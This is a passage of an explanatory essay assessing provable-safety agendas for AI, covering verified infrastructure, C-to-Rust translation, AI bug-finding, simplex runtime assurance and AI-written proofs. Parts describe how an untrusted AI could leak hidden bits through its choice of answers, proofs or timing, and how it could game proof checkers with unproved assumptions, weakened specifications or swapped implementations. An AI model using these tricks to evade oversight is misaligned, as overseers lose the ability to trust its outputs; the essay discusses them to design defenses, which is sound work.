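Ammann argues that preventing large-scale havoc would help people manage the arrival of advanced AI and make relations among the parties involved more stable. This is the least certain of the four routes because it depends on people using the extra time well and on developers not taking a safer world as a reason to go faster.

Hardening infrastructure could work against the other measures it is meant to support. Dalrymple told Cognitive Revolution that an international agreement to slow down is no longer realistic, but that a big warning shot might change this. Secure infrastructure makes warning shots less likely. That is no reason to leave water systems open to attack, but it is hard to say whether fewer incidents would lead to more regulation of AI or less.

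### Is this AI safety work?

In the discussion under Ammann's post, one participant defended verified software as the part of the agenda worth saving. Hatfield-Dodds, who bet against the unpickable lock, replied that fixing the sorry state of software security would be great, and that AI might make it affordable, but that it is "not really an AI safety agenda". He later added that it can of course be part of one.

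The other participant replied that better security would help with AI control, a field that looks for ways to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy. A third participant said that if a company built a well-behaved AI system powerful enough to help slow the global race, another state could steal a copy and use it to defeat that effort. This participant thought the leading companies were nowhere near secure enough to stop a determined state.

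Hatfield-Dodds's objection is strongest for the pumping station. People would want a firewall there even if AI progress stopped tomorrow, and the firewall does nothing about an AI system that the water company itself has put in charge of the pumps. ARIA's own estimate of the benefit, at least a trillion pounds a year, comes from the total cost of cyberattacks and would hold without any new danger from AI. (That total rests partly on what ARIA calls a naive projection of an older estimate.)

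The objection is much weaker for stolen weights and AI agents, because in those cases the AI system itself is what must be protected or guarded against. Advocates who claim that verified infrastructure reduces AI risk should therefore specify which software the proofs cover. The term includes both the software that runs a pumping station and the sandbox that confines an AI agent, and only the sandbox is close to the original purpose of provable-safety research.

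### Cheaper ways to get secure software

Writing proofs takes people and time that could instead go to translating old code into a safer programming language, or to using AI to find flaws that people then fix.

| | Verified gateway | Translation into Rust | Patching with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it rules out | Every violation of the specification, in one component | Memory errors, in nearly all of the translated code | One known flaw at a time |
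| What happens to the old program | It stays, behind the gateway | The new program replaces it | It stays, with small changes |
| What takes longest | Installing the gateway and closing the ways around it | Showing that the new program does what the old one did | Reviewing reports and installing fixes |

Much of the world's basic software is written in C or C++, which allow the kind of memory errors that Ivory rules out. These errors cause about 70 percent of the vulnerabilities in such code, according to *The Great Refactor* (2025), a proposal from the American think tank IFP. The Rust compiler rejects programs that could make these errors, except in sections that programmers mark as unsafe. Rust thus provides its own partial guarantee, with a very modest specification that covers a great deal of code.

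IFP's Great Refactor proposal would use AI to translate 100 million lines of widely used open-source code into Rust before 2030, for about $100 million, or $1 per line. *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* (Wallach, 2026) cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion for rewriting a billion lines, or $1,000 per line. Proving the 9,300 lines of seL4 correct took 11 person-years, or 27 by ARIA's count, which is roughly $300 to $700 per line at $250,000 per person-year. So proof by hand does not look especially expensive next to rewriting by hand. The Great Refactor looks cheap because IFP assumes that AI will make translation about a thousand times cheaper.

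### Does translated code do the same thing?

Wallach manages TRACTOR, a DARPA program that has been developing automatic translation from C to Rust since June 2025. In 2026 he reported that its six teams had so far worked on small, purpose-written test programs and that it was too early to say which approach was winning. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (2026) describes later tests on much larger projects meant to resemble real legacy software.

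Wallach expects that translating the code will be easier than persuading a team to give up its old program. The team will want evidence that the new program is equivalent, but old programs often have poor tests, and the only specification may be the code itself.

*Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) checked how good such evidence is today. Hassnain surveyed 34 translation systems based on large language models and re-tested the 11 that had published both the original C and their Rust in runnable form. He ran both versions on the same inputs and compared the outputs, excluding inputs for which C does not define the behavior. He found 160 defects, with at least one in every system, and 93 of them produced wrong results or crashes on ordinary inputs.

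In one case, when asked for the last three bytes of a file, the original tool printed them, but the Rust version printed the last three lines. The systems' own checks had accepted 86 faulty translations, and in 81 of them the published check had never compared the two programs on an input that would have revealed the fault.

One of the systems, VERT, used a model checker, a tool that proves a property for all inputs up to some limit, which should have given the strongest evidence of all. The published setup fixed the Rust program's input at 12 and gave the copy of the C program only 0 or 1, so the tool never reached the line that compared the results. According to VERT's records, 21 faulty translations passed this check, the same type of failure as IronFleet's broken prover.

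To measure how well his tests catch errors, Hassnain planted errors in translations that had agreed with the original. The tests caught between 20 and 91 percent of them, depending on the system, so the real number of defects is probably higher than the tests found. But the 11 systems are research prototypes, and at least one relied on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Newer models may translate better.

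None of these defects shows that the Rust code is easier to break into than the C code. Many users would accept a few nuisances, such as a tool that prints lines instead of bytes, in exchange for removing most memory errors, but the operator of a power station probably would not. Wallach also warns that a faulty parser (the part of a program that reads incoming data) can be dangerous even in a safe language, because other parts of the program base security decisions on its output.

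### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Patching avoids the problem of equivalence because the old program stays in place. Its benefit also grows nearly in proportion to the number of fixes, since each one removes a flaw for everyone who installs it. In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that by 22 May the model had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects. Outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of these and confirmed 1,726. The projects' maintainers had received 1,596 reports and fixed 97 flaws.

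By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of fixes for 629, or about 12 percent (Anthropic, 2026). The number of reported flaws without a known fix had grown from about 1,500 to about 4,500 in five months. Some of these reports were recent, and maintainers may have fixed flaws without telling anyone. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) cites the security company VulnCheck, which found only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger.

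Anthropic itself says the bottleneck is people's capacity to check and report flaws and to design and install patches. Weak reports make this worse. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Infosecurity Magazine reports that of the 34 he had examined by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were low severity. Good reports take time too. The team behind the encryption library OpenSSL told Infosecurity Magazine (*How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, 2026) that its security inbox had gone from about nine messages a month to about seventy.

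Attackers also benefit from published flaws. Joos (2026), in *AI finds plenty of security flaws*, reports that the median time between the publication of a flaw and its first confirmed use in an attack fell from 120 to 80 days in a year. Many companies need weeks or months to install a patch, according to Alspach (2026), in *Six Months After Mythos, Here’s How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management*. Hurrying is also risky. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, describe a week in November when outages at Microsoft, the American aviation authority and the bank JPMorgan Chase suggested that rushed patches were breaking things.

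According to VulnCheck's count for the first half of 2026, cited by Joos, attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI. This is 1.3 percent, about the same share as for flaws in general. Thousands of unpatched flaws may therefore matter less for ordinary crime than their number suggests. But the share is low partly because human attackers have little time. A capable AI system could try far more of the flaws, like the attacker in the earlier example who tried all ten entry points.

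Ammann makes the related argument that an AI system that finds flaws is as useful to attackers as to defenders, while a proof permanently rules out a whole class of flaws. DARPA's *TRACTOR* page makes a similar argument for Rust, saying that relying on bug-finding tools is not enough. These arguments favor prevention only where it can be done in time, and in a two-year window most old software will at best be patched.

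Proofs make the most sense where a small amount of code protects something valuable from strangers. Wallach's top priority is parsers, the code that reads a program's input. He says handwritten C and C++ parsers are arguably the source of 80 percent of reported vulnerabilities. ARIA's examples include the parts of common internet software that read messages from unknown senders. Researchers using different methods have thus chosen similar starting points.

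### Getting it installed

A verified component reduces risk only once it is installed. IFP notes that critical infrastructure often runs outdated software because operators worry about compatibility, stick to habits or fear disrupting a stable system. ARIA therefore prefers components that engineers can add to an old system without redesigning it. The firewall is one such component, since the pump controller behind it needs no new software. Even so, a utility has to buy the devices, train its staff, manage the keys and search every site for forgotten modems.

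Suppose the window is five years, engineers need one year to build and verify the firewall, and utilities then install it at 10 percent of all sites each year. When the window closes, 40 percent of sites have it. If AI cuts that first year to three months, the share rises only to 47.5 percent. If utilities install it twice as fast instead, the share rises to 80 percent. These figures are invented, but any slow rollout gives a similar result. Eight years passed between Collins Aerospace's convincing flight and a first integration, which suggests that rollouts can be slow. Starting the research takes time as well, since work on TRACTOR began two and a half years after Wallach had the idea in December 2022.

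AI companies are in a much better position than water companies to install such components quickly. A handful of them run most of the strongest models, on recent hardware and software that their own engineers change all the time. If these companies wanted verified software to guard weights and restrict agents, it could cover most of the dangerous systems within months. Weights could still be stolen, however, because a thief can target the least protected company.

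So in a short window, the proofs closest to the program's original purpose may also be the quickest to put to use, but they are not the closest to completion. ARIA says the main open gap is the layer between seL4 and the tools, files and networks that AI agents use, so the companies would have nothing finished to install yet.

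## Do guarantees for narrow domains pay off on their own?

Verified firewalls and sandboxes protect computers. Provable-safety researchers also want to let AI run physical processes, such as a power grid, with a proof that it will stay within safe limits. In its 2024 plan, ARIA aimed to demonstrate this in at least one narrow domain where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. Such a system could pay for itself even if nobody finished the complete program, but it is much less clear that it would make anyone else's AI less dangerous.

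### Grids and chatbots

A power grid suits formal guarantees because engineers understand how it works and can agree on what must not happen. Equations more than a century old relate its voltages, currents and power flows. The specification can be a short list of limits: the voltage stays within a few percent of its target, the frequency stays within a narrow band, and no line carries more current than it can bear. An engineer can read such a list and notice if a limit is missing.

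People also affect a power grid, but mostly through their combined demand. Suppose each of a million households has a 2-kilowatt kettle on with probability 1 percent at a given moment. The average load is 20 megawatts, and if the households act independently, the actual load will almost never differ from that by more than one megawatt, so nobody has to predict what each household will do. But at half-time in a cup final, many households turn their kettles on together, so a sound model needs a much wider limit for that evening.

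Guarantees about averages don't help with a chatbot, because a single conversation can do harm. "Avoid sugar" is fine advice for most people, but it could kill a diabetic whose blood sugar is dangerously low. No equation relates a sentence to what its reader will do next, and nobody can list all the harmful sentences. A rule strict enough to prevent all harm would block almost every answer.

Dalrymple uses a similar criterion. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, he limited the method to uses where people can reliably audit the specification of what counts as a hazard. He also called it "spookily fortunate" that so many well-defined problems concern critical infrastructure. He thinks science already has the right answers at the scale of that infrastructure, because physicists have explored energies and distances far beyond any that affect a power station.

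He is probably right about the physics, but a grid operator also needs facts that physics does not supply, such as which transformer has corroded and how many households installed rooftop solar panels last month.

### A car, a wall and a backup

Even in a suitable domain, it is usually hopeless to prove that a large neural network will always act safely. Engineers can avoid the problem with the simplex architecture, the basis of Ammann's drone example. It pairs an advanced controller, which performs well but has no safety proof, with a simpler backup controller that is proven to keep the system safe. A decision module switches to the backup while the backup can still keep the system safe.

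Suppose an AI system drives a car at 20 meters per second toward a wall 65 meters away. The brakes slow the car by 5 meters per second every second, so it needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 meters to stop. The decision module checks every half-second, during which the car covers 10 meters.

| Time | Distance to the wall | Distance after another half-second of driving | Room to stop? | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
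| 0 s | 65 m | 55 m | Yes | The AI keeps driving |
| 0.5 s | 55 m | 45 m | Yes | The AI keeps driving |
| 1 s | 45 m | 35 m | No | The backup brakes, and the car stops 5 m from the wall |

The check never covers the AI's route, its reasons or the rest of the trip. It covers the next half-second and one braking maneuver.

The design is used in practice. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which takes control of an American F-16 fighter when it is about to hit the ground. Its backup is a fixed maneuver that rolls the aircraft level and pulls up.

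### When the backup has no proof either

A proven backup can be hard to build for a complicated machine. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed that requirement. (Ammann's account of their design has a backup that people can rely on, but it works with a faulty one.) At each time step:

1. The advanced controller outputs one command.
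2. The backup controller extends it into a complete plan, which starts with that command and ends in a state where the machine can remain safely for good. A car could pull over and stop. An aircraft could fly in a circle that no other aircraft crosses.
3. The decision module simulates the plan on a model of the machine and checks every step.
4. If the plan passes, the decision module stores it and carries out its first command. If the plan fails, or the check takes too long, the machine carries out the next command of the last plan that passed.

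The safety proof is a short induction. The machine starts with a safe plan. At every step, it either gets a new plan that has passed the check or continues with the old one, which is still safe, so it always has a safe plan, whatever the two controllers do. People only have to trust the decision module, the first plan and the model of the machine.

Mehmood and colleagues tested this on simulated F-16s flying from all sides toward the center of a circle. Their backup was a set of neural networks that imitate a collision-avoidance system for two aircraft, and nobody had proved these networks safe. With three aircraft and no decision module, two jets passed within 175 feet of each other, and anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. With the decision module, which required 1,500 feet, the jets stayed at least 1,602 feet apart. Fifteen aircraft also crossed safely, clearing the required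 distance by half a foot.

The decision module can also make the AI more useful. With four aircraft, the networks avoided a collision on their own but kept the jets at least 5,342 feet apart, which meant long detours. The decision module let the jets come within 1,600 feet of each other and stay closer to their routes.

Speed may be a problem. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. If computing time grows in proportion to the number of aircraft, a simulation of 15 aircraft that need a decision every two seconds can look only about seven seconds ahead, while the aircraft need almost a minute to reach the center of the circle. More processors would help. A late check does not endanger anyone, because the old plan is still safe. But the first plan was to fly in circles forever, so aircraft whose checks always came late would never arrive.

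### A neural network in charge of a voltage

In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) applied the older design, with a proven backup, to a small simulated grid with solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery. A neural network controlled the voltage at the solar panels' inverter, which converts their current for the grid. The voltage had to stay within 3 percent of 0.48 kilovolts, and the network output a new command every 3.2 milliseconds.

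The backup was a droop controller, which is standard equipment in power engineering. To prove it safe, the researchers constructed a barrier certificate. This is a function h of the grid's state with two properties:

- h is negative in every unsafe state and zero or higher in all others.
- While the backup is in control, h cannot fall through zero, because its rate of change is never negative when h is zero.

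So if h is positive when the backup takes over, the voltage stays safe from then on, and nobody has to calculate its future path. In the simplest setup, h was a polynomial with 41 terms, which a computer can evaluate very quickly. At every step, the decision module predicts what h will be one step later if the network's command goes through. It subtracts the largest possible prediction error and switches to the backup if the result is zero or less, or if the grid might leave the range in which the error estimate holds.

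The researchers then replaced the network with a faulty controller that kept pushing the voltage up. On average, the decision module switched at step 127, and without it the voltage would have exceeded the limit at step 130. The margin was about 9 milliseconds, so the guarantee did not depend on taking control from the AI long before there was danger. In normal runs, the network reached the target voltage in about 30 percent less time than the droop controller, and the decision module never had to switch.

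The proof applies to equations that leave out the behavior of the transmission lines. Damare and colleagues compared these equations with a detailed simulator that the power industry uses. In the set-up of the faulty-controller test, the voltages from the two differed by at most 0.08 percent, and the switch came 0.46 percent below the limit. That is reassuring, but the simulator is also a model, and the researchers did not connect their controller to a real grid.

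Developers of AI agents for grid operators rarely go even this far. According to the tutorial *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), most earlier systems pass on the results of a trusted calculation tool without a separate step that validates the final answer and stops safely if it is wrong.

### What a short horizon leaves out

Proofs over short periods are easier mainly because uncertainty grows with time. Suppose a robot's sensors give its position to within 0.1 meters and its speed to within 0.1 meters per second. A second later it may be 0.2 meters from where the model puts it, and a minute later 6.1 meters. In a crowded room, almost no plan lasting a minute could be proved safe. The simplex design needs only a short prediction, because the sensors measure the position again at the next step. After the plan ends, it relies on a simple argument, such as that a parked car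 doesn't hit anything.

That argument can be wrong. On ice, the car in the example might slow by only 2 meters per second each second. It would then need 100 meters to stop and would hit the wall, even though every check had passed. The decision module would have to take the ice into account.

Some systems also have no safe state to fall back to. A power grid operator can protect equipment by cutting off customers, but those customers may include hospitals.

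Slow harm is harder to deal with. An AI system could keep every voltage within its limits, passing the check at every step, while it drains the reservoir that the grid will need in winter. Engineers could add the reservoir to the specification, but the backup would then need a plan for getting through the winter. Somebody would again need a long-horizon proof, this time accounting for the weather, to show that the plan works.

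So a short-horizon guarantee suits dangers that arrive quickly and that a simple maneuver can avert. But many of the dangers people fear from advanced AI, such as a gradual accumulation of influence, develop slowly.

### Half a trillion cases

The most thorough proofs for a narrow domain concern ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the American aviation authority (FAA) developed for aircraft. To prevent near collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically, it tells pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed.

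ACAS X chooses its advice from a huge table of scores that the developers computed in advance. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) puts the number of cases at half a trillion or more, far too many to verify the table directly. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, therefore worked out a safe region for each piece of advice. The safe region for "climb at 1,500 feet per minute", for example, contains all the positions and speeds from which a pilot who obeys will avoid a near collision. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) restates one of their theorems: if the aircraft start in the safe region, and each new piece of advice is safe in the same sense, they never collide, however often the cycle of advice and motion repeats.

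The proof assumes that the pilot responds as quickly as the FAA's specification expects. For example, two aircraft fly level at the same height, straight at each other, and close at 1,000 feet per second. One pilot is advised to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, which is 25 feet per second. The specification allows five seconds to react and then expects an acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity. After those five seconds, the pilot needs about three more to reach the climb rate, gaining 39 feet. The remaining 61 of the 100 feet needed take another 2.4 seconds. The advice therefore has to come about 10.6 seconds before the aircraft are 500 feet apart, when they are still some 11,000 feet apart. If the pilot takes ten seconds to react instead of five, the aircraft will have climbed only about one foot by the time the two are 500 feet apart.

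When the researchers compared their safe regions with a development version of the table, they found that parts of the table were provably safe and that in some situations its advice conflicted with their theorem. Engineers could examine those situations before any airline relied on the system, so the work was useful without covering the whole table.

Relaxing the assumptions also took a long time. The early proofs required the other aircraft to fly in a straight line. Cleaveland and colleagues removed this restriction in 2021 by treating the encounter as a game between two pilots who decide independently. They proved that a maneuver that prevents the collision always exists, provided that the other aircraft cannot out-accelerate one's own. Even in this orderly domain, the guarantee doesn't cover whether the pilot flies that maneuver. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany,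 although the older warning system had given both crews instructions, because one crew followed an air traffic controller who told them to do the opposite.

### ARIA's first-phase projects

ARIA tried to extend guarantees to domains that nobody had yet described so precisely. In its call for proposals, ARIA (2024) offered £5.4 million to ten teams and planned a second phase of £8.4 million about a year later. The teams were to do preparatory work for AI products in areas such as energy networks, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile-phone networks, with a gatekeeper between the AI and the real process. ARIA said the program's success would depend on showing that the gatekeeper works in a safety-critical domain.

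The best-documented project is SAILS, which covers supply chains for medicines and is led by the start-up HASH. The team interviewed more than 80 people who work in these supply chains, modelled the processes mathematically, and looked for the most promising uses of AI with guarantees. According to ARIA, the team is now working with companies to build and test products. ARIA reports no live deployment from SAILS or any other first-phase project. It has since dropped the second phase, and the existing projects are running to their planned end.

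This is weak evidence against narrow guarantees, because the teams were working without the tools. Dalrymple said in 2026 that the program had so far funded mostly theory and that there was nothing yet for people to try. But the 80 interviews show how much work comes before any proof. Aviation engineers had already agreed on what a near collision is, while a company that ships medicines may first have to find out what its staff do when a refrigerated truck is late, and whether they all do the same thing.

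### Tasks with one right answer

One way to use an untrusted AI system is to run a process step by step. Another is to give it only problems with a provably unique solution, such as Dalrymple's example of designing a protective mask with fifty tiebreakers.

Requiring a single correct answer limits how much information the AI can leak. If 1,024 designs were equally good, a hostile system could hide ten bits in its choice, because 1,024 = 2¹⁰. If only one design is correct, the system can release that design or nothing, which conveys at most one bit. The proof has to stay in the box, because a valid proof can be written in many ways and the AI could encode a message in its choice. Operators should also release answers at fixed times, because the AI could otherwise use delays to send a signal.

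A thousand tasks could still leak up to a thousand bits through the pattern of answers and refusals, enough for a sentence or two. But a system that keeps refusing solvable problems would attract attention. Where uniqueness is too hard to prove, Ammann would accept a proof that limits the number of equally good designs. A limit of 16 would keep the leak to about four bits per task.

The best answer by the specified criteria may still be a bad one. If the people who write the specification forget to forbid toxic coatings, the best mask by their criteria may have one. A long list of criteria may make such accidents more likely, because the optimum is often an extreme design that no human engineer would have tried.

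Dalrymple estimates that 5 to 12 percent of GDP comes from tasks for which people could write such a specification. In a world economy of roughly $110 trillion a year, that would be about $5.5 to $13 trillion. He gave no calculation, so the figure is best read as an experienced person's guess. It covers work that people could specify in principle, given enough time, whether or not anyone has done so. A participant in the discussion of Ammann's essay had asked for this number a year earlier, and no better estimate seems to exist.

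Dalrymple himself called the restriction severe. By his figures, 88 to 95 percent of economic activity falls outside the permitted domains, and anyone who wants AI for that work will have to get it some other way.

### Do many narrow systems add up?

How much a narrow guarantee reduces risk depends on what would have been used without it. If a grid operator was about to give an unverified AI agent control of its switches, a simplex design removes a real danger. If the operator would otherwise have kept its conventional software, the design makes power cheaper or steadier but doesn't make anyone safer from AI. It may even add a little risk by introducing AI where there was none.

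Ammann concedes that each application is narrow, but replies that the method for producing them is general, so people could cover a wide range of uses one at a time. If wide coverage means 200 domains and each takes one team a year, twenty teams would cover 100 domains in five years, or all 200 if shared tools halved the time per domain. Each finished domain keeps its economic value whether or not the next one gets done, so the total value grows roughly in proportion to the number finished, and the plan works fairly well in a short window.

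But the supply of people who can audit specifications may limit the pace more than the tools do. For a model of everything science knows about the Earth, Dalrymple imagined thousands or hundreds of thousands of scientists checking the parts. Two hundred narrow domains would need far fewer auditors, but they would need them all at the same time, and someone qualified to audit a clinical trial can't audit a power grid.

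A verified system can also break an assumption that another system's proof depends on. Suppose the proof for a grid controller assumes that demand never rises by more than 50 megawatts in a minute. Another company sells a system that charges electric cars when power is cheap, with a proof that no car's battery overheats. One evening the price drops, 20,000 cars start charging at 7 kilowatts each, and demand jumps by 140 megawatts within a minute. Both proofs are still valid, but the grid controller's guarantee no longer applies because its assumption has failed. Someone has to check each proof's assumptions against what the systems in other domains do, and that work grows with the number of pairs of domains that interact.

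Even two hundred safe products in narrow domains would not restrain a developer who releases general AI without a gatekeeper, and that developer is the weakest point in the adoption argument. The products may weaken the motive for taking risks, since customers who can buy a guaranteed system for their supply chain have less need of an unguaranteed one. They would also give regulators practice in reading specifications before they have to judge one for a dangerous system. Both benefits are plausible but indirect, and a developer racing to build general AI has little reason to care about either.

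### A whitelist for DNA

A narrow system can protect people from other people's AI either by producing defenses or by guarding a place that an attacker must pass through. Dalrymple's example of a defense is an automated factory that makes protective masks. The proof would show that the factory's robots can make masks and cannot make anything else, such as drones, and it would not have to cover viruses. The masks would work whether a virus came from a guarded AI system, an unguarded one or a human laboratory.

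The DNA synthesizer is the standard example of a place to guard. Omohundro and Tegmark assume a whitelist of permitted sequences, drawn up by, for example, a biosafety board. When Hatfield-Dodds brought up the example in his talk on formal verification, Omohundro replied that they had not proposed a machine that judges which sequences are safe for humans. A gatekeeper between the AI and the synthesizer checks each order against the list, and the synthesizer refuses any sequence not on it. The theorem is then only that the synthesizer never makes a sequence that is not on the list, which is about as easy to specify as a theorem can be.

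The board still has to judge the biology. If it approves a harmful sequence by mistake, the machine will make it. The members also have to consider what someone could build by joining approved pieces. Research depends on new sequences, so a strict list would hold up ordinary laboratories while they wait for approval. Ammann's alternative, a cautious test of whether a virus's proteins could let it into human cells, would leave more room for new work, but the proof would have to cover much more biology. She would refuse only suspicious fragments for which nobody can find an antibody, and would stock antibodies against the rest. She says this is too hard for today's technology.

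Omohundro's version also needs a machine that its owner cannot tamper with, because the chemistry works without the software that enforces the whitelist. Building that hardware is harder than proving the software correct. The whitelist is still the narrow guarantee with the best claim to reduce catastrophic risk by itself, although existing laboratory synthesizers would need it too.

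## Can AI-written proofs bring the complete program within a short window?

Proving seL4 correct took years, and so did proving theorems about collision avoidance. At that pace, nobody could cover every dangerous use of AI before a short development window closes. Supporters of provable safety still have a reason for hope, because the rapid AI progress that shortens the window also makes proofs less work. ARIA writes that proof effort has historically scaled poorly with system size, and that AI tools stand to change this.

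People also don't have to trust the AI that does this work, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Dalrymple compared this to the equations of fluid flow. They can be very hard to solve, but it is easy to measure how far a candidate solution is from satisfying them.

### How much trust the checker removes

A proof checker is a program, and a bug in it could let a false proof through. Lean (2026), a presentation of the proof assistant Lean, describes a defense against this. Lean checks proofs with a small kernel, and other programmers have written independent kernels in different languages. If two kernels disagree about a proof, at least one has a bug. To get a false proof past all of them, an AI system would have to find an error they share.

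An AI system could also tamper with what the kernel checks rather than with the kernel itself. Verification languages usually let a programmer skip a proof or assume a statement without proving it, and anything can be proved from a false assumption. The system could also weaken the specification until every program satisfies it. Benchmark designers therefore have to screen for cheating. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) takes only the parts that the AI was supposed to write, puts them in a fresh copy of the task, and rejects any proof that relies on an unapproved assumption.

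A trick that is harder to catch uses a Lean feature that lets a programmer attach a second, faster version to a function. The theorem is then about the first version, while the computer runs the second. Ye and colleagues look for such tricks with fixed rules and a language model as judge, so their test relies partly on an AI system's judgment, which the proof checker was supposed to make unnecessary. The builders of a real gatekeeper could forbid this feature, but they would have to know about every feature of this kind.

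### Results on mathematical theorems

AI has made its most striking progress on mathematics. The best score on MiniF2F, a collection of formalized mathematics problems, rose from about 50 percent in mid-2024 to 99.6 percent in August 2025, according to *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025). Seed-Prover, the system that reached that score, also proved 78 percent of formalized past olympiad problems.

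These results are weak evidence about software. A contest problem is a single fixed statement, whereas a program changes its data as it runs, and a proof about it has to cover every state the program can reach. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that models do badly on programs in Lean mainly because most of the Lean they were trained on was mathematics.

### Results on software

Bursuc and colleagues use the word "vericoding" for a task in which an AI system receives a formal specification and must write both a program and its proof. One task is to add two binary numbers, each given as a list of zeros and ones. The specification requires the result to be a list of zeros and ones whose value is the sum of the two inputs. Bursuc's team gave thousands of vericoding tasks to nine ordinary models. A model usually had five attempts and saw the error messages after each failure.

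The tasks in Vero are much larger. Ye and colleagues adapted 43 repositories, which are collections of connected program files, from real projects in Python and several verification languages. Each repository has an average of 63 specifications. One specification, for a bank's ledger, requires a newly created account to have a balance of zero. The AI agents had 90 minutes per repository and could use Lean throughout.

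| Test | Date | Task | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | June 2024 | Prove existing programs in Dafny | 68% (Claude 3 Opus) | Not reported |
| DafnyBench | September 2025 | The same | 89% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 96% |
| Vericoding, Dafny | September 2025 | Write and prove mostly single functions | 68% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Vericoding, Verus (for Rust programs) | September 2025 | The same | 31% (GPT-5) | 44% |
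| Vericoding, Lean | September 2025 | The same | 18% (GPT-5) | 27% |
| Vero, Lean | August 2026 | Write and prove whole repositories | 63% (GPT-5.5) | 77%, counting runs in which the agent received the code |

The 82 percent that Tegmark cited for Dafny is the share of tasks that at least one of nine models solved. The best single model solved about two thirds of them.

Dafny's automatic solver does much of the proving, and Dafny's integers have no upper limit. Verus uses integers of limited size, as real machines do, so a proof must also show that every result fits. On arithmetic with numbers too big for one machine word, which cryptography needs, at least one model solved 48 percent of tasks in Dafny but only 5 percent in Verus.

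In less than a year, AI went from solving 18 percent of mostly single-function tasks in Lean to solving 63 percent of tasks covering whole repositories. The two scores are not directly comparable, because Vero's agents could experiment in Lean for an hour and a half, while the earlier models saw their errors only five times. Even so, the later score is higher on a much harder task. Vero's models date from before autumn 2026, so its figures may already be too low for current models.

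### The last few proofs again

GPT-5.5 proved 87 percent of the individual specifications in Vero and completed 27 of the 43 repositories. Its failures must have been concentrated in the harder repositories, because if they had been scattered at random, it would have completed a repository with 63 specifications only about once in 5,000 tries. Nine of the 16 unfinished repositories still lacked more than ten proofs.

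According to Ye and colleagues, the missing proofs in such a repository typically depend on a few shared invariants, statements that stay true whatever the program does. In the ledger, a useful invariant might be that the balances always add up to the deposits minus the withdrawals. An agent that has not found the invariant can retry each of the dozen proofs that need it and fail every time, so using more computing power to repeat the same attempts doesn't help much.

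Ye's team counts only complete repositories as solved. When the agent wrote the code, the code may violate any specification left unproven. Within a single repository, most of the payoff therefore comes only once every specification is proven, as in the example of the ten entry points.

In five cases the agents made the problem easier by replacing a complicated algorithm with a simpler one. They then proved all 250 specifications, after proving only 201 with the original algorithm. The simpler programs were correct but less efficient. The substitution makes sense for a gatekeeper that checks one mask design a day, but not for an operating-system kernel.

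The programs were also small. In the median run, GPT-5.5 wrote 65 lines of code and 1,077 lines of proof, while seL4 has about 10,000 lines of C. Vero contains almost no concurrent programs, which do several things at once. Ye and colleagues also did not test whether agents can keep proofs valid as people change the code.

There is less evidence outside the benchmarks. AI agents proved the compression program lean-zip correct, and the two bugs found later were in code that the proof did not cover. A researcher at zkSecurity has Claude Code write assembly programs together with Lean proofs. These programs run inside a cryptographic system where it may be impossible to find out what went wrong after a failure. Proofs make sense there, but a developer's account of work in progress is weak evidence of how well the approach works.

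People proved the verified systems with the longest records so far, seL4 and HACL\*. ARIA is paying eight teams £22 million to test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware, including code that runs on millions of Android devices.

### Who checks the specification?

Even if AI becomes good enough to prove anything true about any program, somebody still has to decide what to prove. ARIA writes that as proof search grows, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people have to audit carefully.

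*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) shows how hard it is to specify even a tiny program correctly. Suppose a user asks for a program that removes duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the user might want 1, 2, 3, 4, or might want both 2s removed, leaving 1, 3, 4. A proof can show that a program does either, but not which one the user wants. Lahiri concludes that only the user can determine whether a specification is correct.

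Experts also miss mistakes in specifications. GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers labeled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list has no elements to break the rules. The specification should also have required every common element to appear in the result.

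An automatic test found this error. It works on examples for which people already know the right answer:

1. Take the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, whose common elements are 2 and 3. The specification should accept the answer 2, 3. If it does not, it is too strict.
2. Change the answer, for example to an empty list. The specification should now reject it. If it does not, it is too weak.

The test needs no program or proof, so people can run it before anyone writes code. It can find only the weaknesses that the changed answers happen to expose, and someone has to supply the right answers.

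Benchmark specifications can also fail to capture what was intended. Bursuc and colleagues read a small sample of successful solutions and found that about 9 percent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 percent were poor translations of the originals. Roughly a quarter of these successes were therefore valid proofs, but not of quite the intended property.

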